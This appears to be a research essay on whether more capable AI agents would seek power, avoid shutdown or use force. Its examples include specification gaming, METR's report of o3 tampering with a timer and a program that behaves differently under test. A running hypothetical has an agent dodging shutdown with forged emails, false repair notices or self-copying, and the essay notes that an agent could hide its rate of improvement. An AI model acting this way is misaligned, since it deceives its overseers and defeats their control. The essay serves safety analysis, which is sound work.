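In *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (2015), Samuel Bendahan and colleagues varied how much power leaders had. Leaders decided how much they and their followers would earn, and could choose to earn more themselves while leaving the group as a whole worse off. Leaders with more followers or more options made that choice more often. Participants who had scored as more honest were less corrupt at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power over time.

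Katherine DeCelles and colleagues found a larger role for character in *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (2012). People who felt powerful behaved more selfishly if being moral mattered little to how they saw themselves, but not if it mattered a lot. The two studies conflict somewhat, and both involved small stakes and people who knew they were being studied. Together with the dictator games, they suggest that many people keep some scruples when nobody can stop them, but that some people's scruples weaken as their power grows.

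This evidence mostly limits what we can assume about an artificial agent. Power does not make selfishness inevitable, even in humans, and good conduct without power does not show how an agent would behave with it. Part of the human effect may also have a cause that a machine lacks, such as testosterone, which appears in the title of Bendahan's study.

### Would human institutions bind an agent?

Leopold's two countries suggest that much of human restraint comes from outside the person. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, take a similar view. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, says that social norms and institutions make it tolerably safe to delegate to humans, and that AI agents "remain unconstrained" by these norms and institutions. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a related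 workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, notes that people hold one another accountable. For example, an employer can dismiss an employee, and the employee can take the employer to court.

We routinely delegate work to people who are better at it, even when their values differ from ours. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) proves that letting an agent decide everything would require near-perfect alignment, but that letting it decide particular kinds of question can be reasonable even if its values differ moderately from ours. A bank similarly lets a clerk approve small loans without giving the clerk the vault key.

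Whether a given restraint would also bind the software agent depends on how it works.

| Restraint | How it holds back a bank clerk | What it would need to hold back the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Prison and fines | She would lose her freedom and her money | The agent would have to lose something its goal requires |
| Dismissal and a bad reputation | She needs work next year | The agent's goal would have to extend beyond the present task |
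| Shame and conscience | She would feel terrible | Training would have to produce something with a similar effect |
| Dependence on others | Her accomplices may refuse or talk | The agent would have to need people, or copies of itself that might refuse |
| Locked vaults and double signatures | She can't open the vault alone | The agent would have to lack any way around them |

Punishment seems least likely to restrain the agent facing shutdown. Threatening to switch it off adds no deterrent if its manager will do so on Thursday anyway, and for now a legal penalty would fall on the company that runs it. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, argue that society needs both to enforce existing norms on developers and operators and to design new ones that apply directly to AI systems. Enforcing existing norms can work without changing the agent, because a company that fears a lawsuit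 has a reason to limit what its agent can do.

Dependence on other people has restrained even very powerful humans. A ruler needs soldiers, and soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. Cortés needed Tlaxcala as an ally. Afonso received more support from home than the Spaniards did, and his rivals in Portugal eventually had him demoted. An agent that needs human help would face a similar limit, though Kokotajlo imagines an AI gaining that help by advising one side in a human conflict. An agent's copies, if they shared its goal, might be more reliable accomplices than people.

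*Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) recommends the methods humans have long used with self-interested people: setting boundaries, making rules, watching the results and continuing to make corrections. Baum and colleagues want to go further for norms that no gain should override. They want developers to remove the forbidden option, as banks do with access controls and double signatures, rather than rely on the agent to choose well.

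That approach doesn't require a theory of the agent's values, but developers have to know in advance which actions to block. In the manager's case, they could put the off switch on a separate machine and require two people to cancel a shutdown. The agent would then stay off after Thursday even if it had no scruples, unless it found a way into that machine or persuaded both people to cancel the shutdown.

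## Would a more capable agent find the methods that humans find?

Developers can block an action only if somebody has thought of it. Suppose the team responsible for the software agent lists every way it might avoid Thursday's shutdown. They will probably ask what they would try in its place, which works well only if the agent would think of the same methods.

### The order in which ideas arrive

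*Anthropomorphic Optimism* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives a reason to doubt that a more capable agent would find the methods that humans find. It imagines a tribe that expects a shortage. Someone might suggest that each couple have only one child until the shortage ends, but nobody would suggest that couples have as many children as they can and then hunt and eat other couples' children, especially the girls. This second plan never occurs to people in the first place, and neither does hopping everywhere on one leg.

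Most problems have far too many possible solutions to examine one by one, so people go straight to the options that rank high by their own preferences and never think of most of the others. An agent with different preferences will start with different options, and its first idea may be one that no human would have had.

Yudkowsky thinks that people who hear this rarely change their forecasts, and instead find a new argument for why the machine, by its own standards, ought to do what they would have done. The new argument may be sound, but someone who began with a favourite answer has probably not looked hard for others.

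A commenter on the essay objected that humans facing shortages did find harsher methods than birth control, enslaving their neighbours, living off their work and keeping them from having children. Yudkowsky replied that he had never said no human would think of cannibalism, only that it wouldn't occur to his readers and had not occurred to the biologists he was criticising. So a forecaster who relies only on imagination will miss even some methods that humans have used.

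### Wade's beetles

In *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, Yudkowsky names Vero Wynne-Edwards, Warder Allee and J. L. Brereton among the pre-1966 biologists who believed that predators would limit their own breeding to avoid exhausting their prey. They reasoned that foxes that ate all the rabbits would starve, so groups of foxes that limited their breeding would outlast the others and spread into their territory. Biologists call this process group selection.

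The difficulty is that the rabbits a restrained fox leaves alone also feed the cubs of unrestrained foxes. Restraint can spread only if

*C*/*B* < *F*<sub>ST</sub>

where *C* is what restraint costs the fox, *B* is what its neighbours gain and *F*<sub>ST</sub> measures how closely related the fox is to those neighbours on average. If restraint costs a fox two cubs and lets its neighbours raise ten more, the relatedness has to exceed 0.2. In a simulation that Yudkowsky cites, restraint survived alongside selfishness in groups of 25 and died out in groups of 50.

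In *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium*, Wade (1976) created the right conditions artificially, using red flour beetles. He started each population with 16 adults and counted the adults after 37 days. In one treatment, he founded the next round from the populations with the most adults, and in another, from those with the fewest. In a control series, each population founded one successor, so selection could act only among individuals within a population.

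Both treatments worked quickly. The control populations also shrank, from more than 200 adults to about 50 over nine rounds, but the populations selected for low numbers ended up much smaller.

Yudkowsky says that the adults in these small populations evolved to eat eggs and larvae, especially female larvae. Wade's paper supports only part of this. On average, the small populations matched or beat the controls on every trait he measured that should have raised their numbers. Wade could explain their small size only by looking at each population separately. Some ate more of their young than the controls did, while others developed more slowly or laid fewer eggs. He concluded that a population can stay small in many ways. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Deep atheism and AI risk*, says he doesn't see Yudkowsky's result in Wade's paper, and nothing in the paper appears to single out females.

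Laying fewer eggs is fairly close to what the early biologists had predicted, so selection did produce something like their solution in some populations. In others it produced cannibalism, which they had overlooked. The experiment is therefore a good reason to add unpleasant solutions to a list of forecasts without removing the pleasant ones.

A later experiment with hens shows more clearly how selection can produce aggression that nobody wanted. Prosocial World's *Truth and reconciliation for group selection 14: Group selection in the laboratory* describes how the animal breeder William Muir tried to increase egg production by breeding from the best layer in each cage, but production fell. The best layers had laid more partly by suppressing their cage-mates, and after six generations their descendants were plucking and killing one another. When he instead bred from all the hens in the most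 productive cages, production rose by 160 per cent in six generations.

Muir counted eggs in both cases. When he counted them hen by hen, a hen could come out ahead by any means, including by attacking her neighbours. A company that ranks its agents by individual output could make the same mistake if an agent can improve its rank by slowing down the others.

### Machines that met the letter of the task

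There are many similar cases in machine learning. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Ivaylo Popov and colleagues at DeepMind trained a simulated robot arm to place a red Lego brick on a blue one. One of their rewards depended on the height of the red brick's underside, since lifting the brick raises its underside. The arm learned to flip the brick upside down instead, which also raises the underside and is easier than lifting.

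In *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described an agent trained on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle forever, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but the agent scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average.

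An obstacle can also produce behaviour that looks like deception. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2020) collects dozens of anecdotes from researchers. In one, Charles Ofria was studying small programs that copied themselves and mutated. He wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster, so he tested every mutant in a separate environment and deleted any that copied faster than its parent. Copying speeds rose anyway, because the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received the test environment's inputs and to copy quickly elsewhere. This required no awareness of being watched, since Ofria's test had deleted every fast program that did not behave this way.

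Researchers report such cases because they are surprising, while an arm that lifts the brick as intended goes unreported. The cases therefore show that trained systems can find solutions their designers missed, but not how often. Many of these solutions are also less alien than they first appear. People exploit badly worded targets all the time, though designers seem to forget this when they write one. For example, when the French colonial government in Hanoi paid a bounty for rat tails in 1902, people cut off the tails and let the rats go.

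Nearly all these systems got past the obstacle by going around it or by passing a test dishonestly. None of them made threats, but we can infer little from that, because a robot arm, for example, has no way to make one.

### Go and chess

Board games allow a fairer comparison, because humans and machines have the same goal and the same legal moves.

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one. Some commentators took its 37th move in the second game for a mistake. AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing that move at about one in 10,000.

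AlphaGo had learned partly from human games, but its successor AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself. David Silver and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017) that it rediscovered many of the opening sequences that professionals play in the corners, then increasingly played some variations of its own. Human beginners learn early about ladders, long chases in which one player keeps threatening to capture the other's stones, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in its training. Silver and colleagues also trained a similar network on human games, and it predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network but lost to it.

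The results for chess look more like convergence. AlphaZero, which also taught itself, independently found the twelve openings that humans play most often online, according to a 2018 paper by Silver and colleagues.

If winning and predicting humans are different skills, a program built to predict human moves should do so better than a stronger chess program. Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested this in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020). They trained a set of networks called Maia on millions of online chess games, each network on games by players of a particular strength. At its best, Maia predicted the exact human move slightly more than half the time. The much stronger engines Stockfish and Leela never did better than about 46 per cent, because they are designed to find good moves and people often play bad ones.

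Humans can learn to understand some of the moves they miss. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero that were rare in human games and kept only those that another network could learn from examples. Four top grandmasters then tried positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's answers and tried new positions. All four improved, but some of the gain may have come from practice, since the study had so few players and no control group. The grandmasters could apparently understand ideas they had not found in decades of play.

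The record of human methods can therefore catch up with what artificial agents find. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. The professionals' moves became better and more novel after AlphaGo appeared.

More capable agents can also miss things that humans notice. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit KataGo, a superhuman Go program. It won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, even though it lost to amateurs at ordinary Go. It lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then captured the whole ring, a danger KataGo apparently did not detect. A strong human amateur learned the trick and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

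### The language models of 2025

Research from 2025 offers mixed evidence on whether language models solve problems in more human ways than the game-playing programs did. They might, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing, whereas the game-playing programs had information only about their games.

In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), Claas Beger and colleagues gave people and several models a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured squares before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule. When the grids were presented as text, some models answered as accurately as people did. But Beger and colleagues also asked for the rule behind each answer, and the best models gave the intended rule far less often than people did. These models often relied on superficial patterns that happened to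 produce the right grid, so comparing only the answers would have overstated how closely their methods resembled people's.

A model can also describe using a human method when it actually used a different one. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the two together gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the one.

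Models of that generation also found ways to meet a task's literal requirements without doing what the user wanted. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, described asking OpenAI's model o3 to make a program run faster. The model found the correct answer that the scoring software had already calculated, returned it and interfered with the timer. METR later asked it ten times whether such behaviour fitted the user's intentions, and it answered no every time. Although users didn't want this method, a dishonest programmer might have thought of it too.

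Mathematics gives stronger evidence of convergence. In *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Alexander Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a system on more than 50 open problems. The system uses language models to rewrite programs repeatedly and keeps the best versions. It matched the best known result on about three quarters of the problems and improved on it in about a fifth. The models were trained on a great deal of human mathematics, though, so the agreement may be due partly to that training and not only to the problems themselves.

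### Expecting a win without knowing the moves

An ordinary chess player facing Stockfish can predict that they will lose, but not which moves Stockfish will make. Arbital calls this Vingean uncertainty, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

Chess ratings show how confident one can be about the result. If one player is rated *d* points above another, the formula that chess federations use gives that player an expected score of

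1/(1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>)

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 1/2. With equal ratings this is 0.5. It rises to about 0.91 with a lead of 400 points and 0.99 with a lead of 800. Nothing in the formula refers to a move.

An exception, according to Arbital, is a problem whose best solution we know, because we can then predict the moves as well. Anyone who has mastered noughts and crosses can predict that a perfect player will block a row of two. Bostrom similarly argues that greater intelligence makes convergent goals easier to predict, but not the particular acts that serve them. A more intelligent agent is more likely to think of plans that "do not readily occur to us", and he suggests that a superintelligence might exploit physical phenomena that nobody has yet discovered. His claims about goals and acts are compatible because the first concerns whether the agent sees a reason to act,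 and the second how many ways of acting it can find.

The more plans an agent considers, the harder it is to guess which one it will choose. Suppose its developers have thought of ten ways it could avoid being shut down, and the agent considers *N* ways, including those ten. If each is equally likely to be the best, the probability that the developers have thought of the best one is 10/*N*. That is about 83 per cent when *N* is 12 and 1 per cent when *N* is 1,000.

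### Why different searchers may still agree

That calculation's weak point is its assumption that every plan is equally likely to be the best. People have worked on many problems for a long time, and they may favour certain solutions because those solutions are hard to beat. The other 990 plans make no difference if the best one is already among the ten on the developers' list.

One reason to expect a more capable agent to find the methods humans find is that both face the same physics. Arbital describes a traveller who lands on an unknown planet and finds huge metal pipes crossed by superconducting cables. The traveller could guess that somebody built the structure without knowing what the builders wanted, because moving materials and energy efficiently helps with many projects. Costs narrow the options further, since agents with little else in common will usually buy identical goods from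 the cheaper supplier.

Human opponents also limit an agent's options. A lie to the manager works only if the manager believes it, and people tend to believe certain kinds of story, such as an urgent request from somebody important. An agent that had never read about fraudsters could learn this by experimenting on managers, and might still arrive at a trick that fraudsters have used for centuries. The methods would be similar because both exploit what people tend to believe.

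Greater capability can strengthen this effect. Arbital argues that two very strong chess engines are more likely than two weak ones to solve a problem the same way, at least when a human could solve it too, because weak players have more individual quirks. Another commenter on *Anthropomorphic Optimism* argued more generally that dangerous minds will be those that reason more or less correctly, and that correct reasoning leads to the same conclusions, just as the shortest route between two points is a straight line for everybody. Someone else replied that evolution regularly defeats humans without reasoning at all.

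However, agreement between systems doesn't always mean they have found the best answer. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when different companies had built them. The laws of physics don't favour those errors, so the models probably shared them because they had learned from similar material.

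How often different searchers find the same solution seems to depend on how many good solutions the problem has. Strong chess players will choose the same move when a position has one forced checkmate, but in a quiet position they may have five moves of almost equal value to choose from. Wade's small populations faced the same selection in the same laboratory but reached low numbers in different ways, because several ways worked. Even in Go, which has fixed rules and a fixed board and which professionals had studied for centuries, AlphaGo played a move that almost none of them would have chosen.

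A company's computer system probably resembles the quiet position more than the forced checkmate. It has many accounts and scheduled tasks, some of which nobody remembers, and few people have searched it for ways an agent could stay switched on. Persuading a manager is different, because people have long practised it.

### The three levels in the manager's case

A more capable agent is more likely to get past the shutdown, provided it wants to and a way exists. Human methods help us predict whether it will succeed, even if it never uses them. Arbital points out that if we can see one good strategy, we should expect a sufficiently capable agent to do at least as well with whatever strategy it uses. Suppose a forged email from a client would have a 60 per cent chance of keeping the agent running. If the agent could send one and has no scruples about it, its chance of staying on should be at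 least 60 per cent, and may be higher if it knows a better method. However, KataGo's defeats show that even a very strong agent may have a blind spot that lowers this figure.

The kind of method is harder to predict, but the five kinds are still useful for describing unfamiliar plans. If the agent discovers that the shutdown program skips any machine marked as under repair, and marks its own machine that way, it has still deceived somebody. How often the agent uses each kind may change, though. A manager can be asked for two more weeks in a limited number of ways, while a large computer system may contain thousands of ways around him. Other things being equal, a wider search should therefore find more new ways to go around or deceive than new ways to ask. The use of force and threats depends more on what the agent would lose by it, and finding many ways to threaten someone doesn't make threatening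 worthwhile.

Developers usually won't be able to predict the specific action a more capable agent will take. They might if the agent has only one good option, or if its best option exploits a well-known human weakness. Otherwise they are like an amateur trying to guess a grandmaster's next move who also doesn't know all the rules.

They can make up for some of this by checking results instead of guessing at methods. On Friday the manager can check whether the agent's machine is still drawing electricity. This catches the forged email, the false repair notice and any trick nobody thought of, unless the trick was to move the agent to another machine.

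## Does greater capability make force more or less attractive?

Using force carries risks that making a request doesn't. The agent may lose, and even if it wins, it may destroy something it wanted. Greater capability reduces these risks, which seems to make force more attractive. But a more capable agent should also be better at bargaining, so it may get nearly everything it wants without a fight.

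Political scientists have long asked why states fight despite the losses. *Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan, 2025) describes how the field moved from seeing war as a pursuit of victory to seeing it as a failure of bargaining. James Fearon wrote the standard statement of the newer view.

### Why rivals usually have a deal they both prefer

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, points out that war is wasteful for both sides, because agreeing to the same outcome beforehand would have saved the lives and money they spent fighting. An explanation of a war therefore has to show both that a state expected to gain from fighting and why it didn't get as much by negotiating.

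Suppose A and B dispute a territory worth 1, and each values a share of it in proportion to its size.

1. If they fight, A wins the whole territory with probability *p*. Fighting costs A an amount *c*<sub>A</sub> and B an amount *c*<sub>B</sub>.
2. War is worth *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to A, so A prefers any larger share to fighting.
3. War is worth 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub> to B, so B would rather let A have any share smaller than *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub> than fight.
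4. Both costs are above zero, so there are always shares between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>, and both sides prefer these to war.

If A would win with probability 0.7 and each side loses 0.1 by fighting, both prefer any deal that gives A between 0.6 and 0.8.

The result holds only if the sides can divide what they are disputing and don't enjoy gambling for high stakes or fighting for its own sake. It doesn't require anger, pride or anything else peculiar to humans, so it could apply to a person and a machine. It also adds to the imbalance-of-power hypothesis. Ten chimpanzees can attack a lone male at little risk to themselves, but the result suggests it also matters that he has no way to offer them a deal.

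Now suppose A becomes much more capable, so that it would win with probability 0.99 and fighting would reduce its payoff by only 0.01. War is then worth 0.98 to A. A deal still exists, but B keeps at most 0.02. If fighting still reduces B's payoff by 0.1, war is worth −0.09 to B, so B would rather give up everything than fight.

In this example, greater capability changes what B has to give up to avoid a fight, but doesn't make A any more likely to fight. Someone who counted only acts of violence would call A peaceful, and would also overlook a gang that gets monthly payments from a shopkeeper by threatening him.

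### How the deal can fail

The two sides may disagree about who would win. In one of Fearon's examples, two players can split $100 or fight over it. A fight costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum, so it is worth $30 to each, and both prefer an even split. But if each player is certain of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy both.

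These disagreements are more dangerous when the sides lose less by fighting. In the territory example, fighting sets each side back by 0.1, whoever wins, so A's estimate of its chance of winning has to exceed B's estimate of that chance by at least 0.2 before no deal is acceptable to both. If A's loss falls to 0.01, a difference of 0.11 is enough.

Fearon argues that rational opponents can fail to correct the error by comparing what they know, because each side has private information and a reason to misrepresent it. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and if Japan had explained how it planned to win, the plan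 might have stopped working.

The software agent could be in Japan's position if it had found a fault in the company's systems that would let it survive a shutdown. Telling the manager about the fault might persuade him to negotiate, but he would more likely have somebody repair it.

A more capable agent should at least estimate the odds better. Fearon writes that he knows of no clear case in which leaders in a crisis took an opponent's refusal to back down as a sign that their own side was less likely to win. If he is right, some wars may come from a reasoning error that a capable agent wouldn't make, though the people facing it still might.

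A deal can also fail because nobody can divide the thing in dispute. If the agent needs two more weeks to finish its project, one week may be worth nothing to it. Fearon thinks this problem is rarer than it looks, because the sides can add money or other favours to the deal, or draw lots, as Mafia bosses have apparently done for construction contracts. The political scientist Robert Powell (2006) argues that a range of acceptable deals exists even when the thing can't be divided. The manager and the agent could toss a coin for the two weeks, for example, though the loser would then have to accept the result.

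### A rival that will be stronger tomorrow

Getting the loser to accept the result is a commitment problem. Both sides would like a deal, but one will later have a reason to break it, and nobody can make that side comply.

Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers. Both would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff to enforce a truce, neither can trust the other to keep it. Players in the repeated prisoner's dilemma had a reason to cooperate because a betrayed partner could retaliate in the next round, but a dead gunslinger or a switched-off agent can't retaliate.

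Striking first can make a truce unstable even if it doesn't guarantee victory. Suppose A would win with probability 0.8 by attacking first but only 0.5 if B attacked first. If the combined costs of fighting are 0.2, no truce is stable, because the difference of 0.3 is larger than the costs. Fearon doubts that this alone often causes wars. European leaders in 1914 thought that striking first was a great advantage, but they had lived at peace for years with the same weapons.

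He considers changes in relative power more important. Suppose some humans and an AI system dispute resources worth 1 this year and 1 next year, and the winner of a war keeps them for both years. The humans are stronger now but expect the AI to overtake them.

| What the humans do | What they can expect | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Fight this year | A 0.8 chance of winning 2, less a cost of 0.1 | 1.5 |
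| Wait | At most 1 this year and 0.1 next year | 1.1 |

Next year the AI will win a war with probability 0.95, and fighting will reduce its payoff by 0.05, so war will be worth 0.9 to it. It won't settle for less, which leaves the humans at most 0.1. They therefore fight this year.

Both sides could have done better. If the AI also loses 0.1 from a war this year, fighting is worth only 0.3 to it. A deal that gave the humans everything this year and 0.6 next year would leave them with 1.6 and the AI with 0.4. But nothing would stop the AI from demanding 0.9 next year.

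In this example, the humans fight because they fear the peace terms the AI will be able to impose, not because they expect it to attack them. The AI needn't be hostile or secretive, since the two sides understand each other perfectly. A much smaller change in power could also lead to war. With the same costs, the humans would fight whenever they expected the AI's chance of winning to rise from 0.2 to more than 0.55.

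So an agent's growing capability can lead to force while the agent is still weak, and humans may be the ones who use it. An agent that foresees this has a reason to act first or to hide how quickly it is improving. Fearon notes that a rising state may instead give up some of its new strength so that its rival no longer has a reason to attack.

The manager's problem is similar. He might give the agent two more weeks if it would then accept the shutdown, and the agent might prefer this to a struggle on Thursday. But in two weeks it may have learned to copy itself to another machine, and then it would have no reason to accept the shutdown. So he switches it off on Thursday. A shutdown control that the agent can't reach would help them both, because he could grant the extra time without trusting the agent.

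### Goldstein on war between humans and AI

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this theory to AI systems that have roughly human-level power, goals that conflict with ours and the ability to reason about what others will do. He sees a significant chance of war between them and humanity, even if both sides act rationally.

One reason is that humans and AIs may misjudge their odds of winning. An AI's score on a multiple-choice test doesn't show how likely it is to win a conflict, there has been no earlier war between humans and AIs to learn from, and biological weapons may not harm a machine. Goldstein admits that two sides can find a war hard to predict and still agree on the odds. But he thinks humans and AIs would probably disagree, because they may analyse evidence differently and many people may refuse to believe that an AI could beat them.

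His argument about changes in power seems stronger because it doesn't require anyone to make a mistake. Powell also finds that large, rapid changes in power can make bargaining break down. AI systems improve as developers add data and computing power, and they may help design their successors. They also sometimes seem to acquire abilities suddenly, though *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer et al., 2023) argues that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the tests.

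Some compromises would change the balance of power. An agent that people allow to improve itself a little will be stronger in the next negotiation, and one that accepts an off switch will be weaker. States face the same problem when they bargain over strategically important land. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, partly because it expected Stalin to use the advantage to demand more. Fearon thinks this may have contributed to a war that neither side wanted.

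Goldstein also worries that a war between humans and AI would be hard to limit. Humans at war sometimes spare cities or avoid using poison gas because each side expects the other to do the same. An AI may have no cities or civilians that humans could spare in return, and its data centres may be inside human cities.

He gives an example in which each side gets 0.4 from a limited war and 0.1 from a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. So each side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do so, which may be hard to believe of an opponent it has never fought in a war.

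To reduce the danger, Goldstein recommends measuring AI capabilities better, limiting how fast they grow, and giving AI systems property and contract rights so that they would lose trade if they fought. He also suggests bringing them into democratic institutions or giving them a territory of their own, such as Antarctica. Giving them territory fits awkwardly with his analysis, because it could also make them more powerful.

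His analysis covers only rivals of broadly comparable strength. He accepts that strategic models of conflict don't apply to humans who step on ant-hills, because the stronger side loses less by fighting as the gap in power widens.

### The case for compromise

In the online introduction to *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein says that a discussion between Matthew Barnett and Wei Dai on the forum LessWrong partly inspired his paper. Barnett, who is more optimistic, predicts in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* that AIs whose goals differ from ours will campaign for legal rights instead of trying to overthrow human institutions. They could then take jobs, own property and trade with people, which might leave people better off.

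This forecast doesn't depend on AIs being kind. A commenter on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* cites Fearon and notes that simple economic models treat people as having entirely different aims, yet economists don't conclude that people will constantly be at war.

Supporters of this view add that a takeover may become less worthwhile as it becomes easier, because a stronger agent can also get a better deal. In the territory example, when A has a 0.7 probability of winning at a cost of 0.1, outright victory is worth 0.9, which is 0.3 more than the worst deal A would accept. When the probability rises to 0.99 and the cost falls to 0.01, victory is worth 0.99, only 0.01 more than the worst acceptable deal.

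However, a peaceful deal may leave people with a very small share of the economy. That could be enough to live well, since two per cent of an economy that had grown a hundredfold would be twice what humanity has now. But people also need particular things, such as farmland and breathable air, and a share of total wealth won't protect these if the stronger side has another use for them.

Trade also doesn't guarantee people a living. Two partners can both gain by specialising even if one is better at everything, but they gain only compared with not trading. Suppose a field is worth 5 a year to an agent if people farm it and sell the agent their crops, and 50 if solar panels cover it. If the farmers' property rights are secure, the agent has to buy the field, and they may be happy to sell. If nobody can enforce those rights, the agent only has to offer the farmers slightly more than they would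 gain by resisting, and they may gain nothing by resisting.

Barnett's forecast therefore depends on who enforces the law once AI systems are stronger than people. AI systems might respect one another's property while agreeing to ignore ours. Similarly, human settlers have often driven people off their land and then carefully recorded sales of it among themselves.

According to *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, classic arguments about AI risk rely heavily on the idea that AIs could take over easily. That assumption is also questionable. If takeover isn't easy, an AI has to weigh what it might gain against the chance of failure. A plot may leak, for instance, especially if it needs many accomplices.

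### Bees, jellyfish and sea cows

A broader argument for expecting peace is that creatures with conflicting interests usually end up cooperating, avoiding each other or ignoring each other. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander among their young, perhaps because the wolves keep other predators away and find rodents more easily near the monkeys. Humans benefit from bees, swim away from jellyfish and rarely think about plankton. An AI with its own goals might likewise find humans useful, or not worth the trouble of fighting. Greater capability would make it easier for the AI to kill humans, but also to cooperate with them or avoid them.

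Counting relationships between species makes this argument look stronger than it is. Humans leave most species alone because humans and those species rarely want the same things. The relevant cases are those in which the weaker creature is in the stronger one's way or is itself something the stronger one wants. In 1741, a Russian expedition reached the North Pacific islands where Steller's sea cow, a huge, slow marine mammal, lived. Hunters killed the animals for food, and the species was extinct within about 30 years. Counting only today's relationships also leaves out every species that has already died out.

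Greater capability can change which option is best, even if it makes every option easier. Suppose removing a rival takes 100 units of effort, while avoiding it takes 3 units a year for 20 years, or 60 in total. Avoidance takes less effort. If greater capability reduces removal to 10 units and avoidance to 1 unit a year, removal takes less effort, at 10 units instead of 20. With other figures, the change could go the other way.

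A stable relationship may also be a bad one. Chickens have become one of the most numerous birds on Earth because they are useful to humans, but few people would want an AI to keep them the way humans keep chickens.

### Absolute power and many comparable powers

Tarsney argues that an agent's interest in seeking power depends on how much power it could get. He defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever an agent wants, it can do at least as well with absolute power as in any other situation, and near-absolute power is almost as good. An agent that would otherwise have very little influence might therefore accept large sacrifices or risks to get such power. An agent has less reason to seek power if its prospects are already very good or if seeking power would require very large sacrifices.

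Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to predict much less in a world of many comparable powers, where no agent can realistically hope for absolute power. Seeking more power there is risky and may rule out other things the agent wants, such as a quiet private life.

When agents want different things and won't defer to one another, each can get its way only if the others can't stop it, so relative capability matters more than absolute capability. If a hundred companies each have an equally good agent and all the agents improve together, none gains an advantage over the others. An agent that attacked one company would still face the other ninety-nine. But every agent would be stronger relative to the people it works for, who would be safe only as long as the agents didn't combine against them.

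### Experiments with more capable agents

Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind tested how one kind of capability affects aggression in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017). They trained pairs of simple agents in two simulated games. In Gathering, the agents collected apples and could fire a beam at each other. Two hits removed the target from the game for a while. In Wolfpack, the agents hunted prey and received a larger reward if both were nearby when one caught it.

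The researchers varied the size of the agents' neural networks, since larger networks can learn more complex behaviour. Agents with larger networks were more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues suggested this was because hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking up apples, and hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone. Greater capability therefore favoured the harder behaviour in both games. The agents were also more aggressive when apples were scarce.

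These agents couldn't negotiate, and they lost only time by firing. More recent experiments used language models, which can talk to one another, but the results are still mixed. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Giorgio Piatti and colleagues had groups of models share a resource, such as a stock of fish, that would run out if they took too much. Only the most capable models sustained it with any reliability, and even the best succeeded in fewer than 54 per cent of runs.

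Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado found the opposite pattern in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025). In one of their games, a model could keep its points or contribute them to a pool that benefited everyone. OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed 96 per cent of the time, while o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, contributed only 20 per cent. An individual model scored higher by keeping its points, so o1 may have been better at working this out. The fishing groups had a reason to hold back because they had future catches to protect.

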